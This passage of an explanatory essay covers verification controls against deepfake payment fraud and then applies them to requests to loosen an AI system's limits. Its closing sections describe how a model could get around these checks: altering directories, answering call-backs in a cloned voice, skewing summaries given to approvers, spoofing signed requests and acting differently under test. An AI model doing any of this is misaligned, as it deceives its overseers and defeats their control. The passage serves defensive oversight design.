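A 24-hour hold doesn't stop a fraud by itself, because a deceived employee can keep quiet that long, especially after signing a non-disclosure agreement. The hold needs to trigger a notice that gives someone who hasn't spoken to the supposed executive enough information to question the payment. The back office that stopped the New York bank's transfer was in that position.

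Delaying a payment usually costs little. At an interest rate of 3% a year, a one-day hold costs about 1/12,000 of the payment. If the hold would always expose a fraud and the company would otherwise lose all the money, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 1 in 12,000, whatever the size of the payment. If the hold would expose only half of frauds, the threshold is 1 in 6,000. Missing a real deadline can cost far more than interest, but companies usually know about real acquisitions weeks in advance and can arrange the payments early.

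Payment limits cap the loss when every check fails, but they have to apply to totals as well as single payments. The 15 transfers in the Arup fraud averaged about HK$13 million, so a limit of HK$20 million per transfer might not have stopped any of them. A limit of HK$20 million a week on all transfers to unfamiliar accounts would have saved about nine-tenths of the money.

Acting quickly helps a victim who has already sent the money. In March 2025 Singapore's police, its national cybersecurity agency and the financial regulator MAS told companies to call the bank immediately if they suspect a scam, so that it can try to block the payment.

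### Keys that identify a device or a sender

An approver can use a cryptographic key to sign approvals, just as a camera can use one to sign its photographs. The company registers the finance director's phone or security key in person. The device keeps a private key, and the company stores the matching public key.

When a payment needs approval, the company's system sends the device the amount, the receiving account and a random number. The director unlocks the device, and it signs all three together. The system then checks the signature with the public key. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old signature, and changing the receiving account afterwards would invalidate the signature. The check doesn't rely on the director's voice or face, and there is no code to read out to a caller.

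A valid signature shows that someone with the registered, unlocked device approved those exact details, but that person may not be the director. The employers of the North Korean IT workers were dealing with the right laptops, but other people were controlling them from overseas. A key that someone has to touch would stop a remote worker acting alone, but not a worker with a helper in the US who was willing to press it.

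The easiest attack is often on the procedure for replacing a lost phone. If the help desk will register a new phone for anyone who sounds like the finance director, the whole system is only as secure as a voice check. NCC Group's testers have used cloned voices to get passwords reset in this way. A replacement should require an in-person visit, or confirmation from two colleagues who know the director and have seen them.

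Keys also offer no protection when the real approver has been misled. Fideuram's chairman could have signed his order with a secure key, just as a president could use valid launch codes after a false warning.

### Emergencies and senior people

Verification procedures take staff time. The double-checks that Westbrook and colleagues describe took 6.4 minutes each, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. At that rate, a company checking 1,000 large payments a year would use less than three weeks of one person's time. Checking every small invoice the same way could take several full-time staff, who would probably start confirming payments without looking.

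Emergencies are harder to handle because an attacker will usually claim to have one. A company can prepare by naming deputies who are always reachable and by setting a lower limit for urgent payments. It can also require fewer approvals for actions that are easy to undo. One person should be able to freeze an account at night, but sending €50 million abroad should always need two people, even if this occasionally harms a genuine deal.

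Senior people may think the checks don't apply to them. The software company Tandem's *2026 Deepfakes Report* (2026) recommends applying checks to everyone, including executives and important suppliers. If a chief executive can phone to waive a call-back, so can anyone with a clone of the chief executive's voice. Any request to waive the call-back therefore needs at least as strong a check as the payment itself.

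Staff may also be afraid to apply an existing rule when a request comes from someone senior. Executives can help by thanking people who call them back to check a request, particularly when the request was genuine and the call was a nuisance.

The NSA recommends rehearsals that include the executives attackers are likely to target. Tandem polled 85 people from financial institutions during a webinar on deepfakes, and most of their organisations had not held a rehearsal. Only about 8% of respondents had high confidence that their staff could recognise a deepfake attack. Tandem sells software for managing these risks, but the people it polled had chosen to attend a webinar on the subject, so other institutions may be even less prepared.

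### Checks on a request to loosen an AI system's limits

The same procedures can protect a decision to give an AI system more freedom. Suppose a company runs a model without internet access, and an engineer receives a message that appears to come from the head of safety, approving a connection for one project. The engineer can call the head of safety, require a second approval, wait a day and ask for a signature from a registered key. If an outsider sent the message, these checks work much as they do for a payment.

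These checks may fail if the AI system itself sent the message and can reach the channel used for the check. A model that can edit the staff directory could change the number the engineer rings. If it also controls the internet phone system, it could answer the call in a cloned voice. A code phrase is useless if the model transcribes the meeting where people agree on it. The Ferrari executive's question would also be useless if the real Vigna had recommended the book by email and the model could read his mail.

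A second approver helps little if both approvers rely on a summary that the model wrote. That pushes the correlation towards 1 and, in the earlier example, the chance of fooling both towards 20%. To reduce that chance, the second approver should work from the raw records of what the model did, preferably in a copy that the model can't alter. If the approvers use AI to read those records, they should not both use the model under review.

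Signing keys are more secure, provided the private key stays on a separate device. Even then, a model that controls the engineer's computer could display a request for access to one folder while having the device sign a request for full internet access. The device therefore needs its own screen to show what the engineer is about to approve. Meeting the head of safety in person is slower but needs no trusted equipment.

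A delay before deciding on a model's request for looser limits gives reviewers time to test the model's claims. If the request was sound, the model's developers lose only some work. The existing limits have to stay in force during the wait, and an unanswered request has to count as refused. One person should be able to tighten the limits immediately, as with freezing a bank account, but loosening them should require two people.

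An organisation also has to repeat this analysis each time it grants a model more access. A team might let a model read and send Slack messages to help with routine work. That seems minor, but if managers approve internet access over Slack, the model can now read and send messages in the system used for that approval. Before extending any permission, someone should list the phones, directories, message systems and logs used for later checks, and find out whether the model could read or change them.

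None of these checks can show whether the model is safe to release, because a genuine approval may rest on misleading test results. Judging its safety requires evidence about its behaviour from a source it could not influence, such as records of its work when it had no sign that anyone was testing it.
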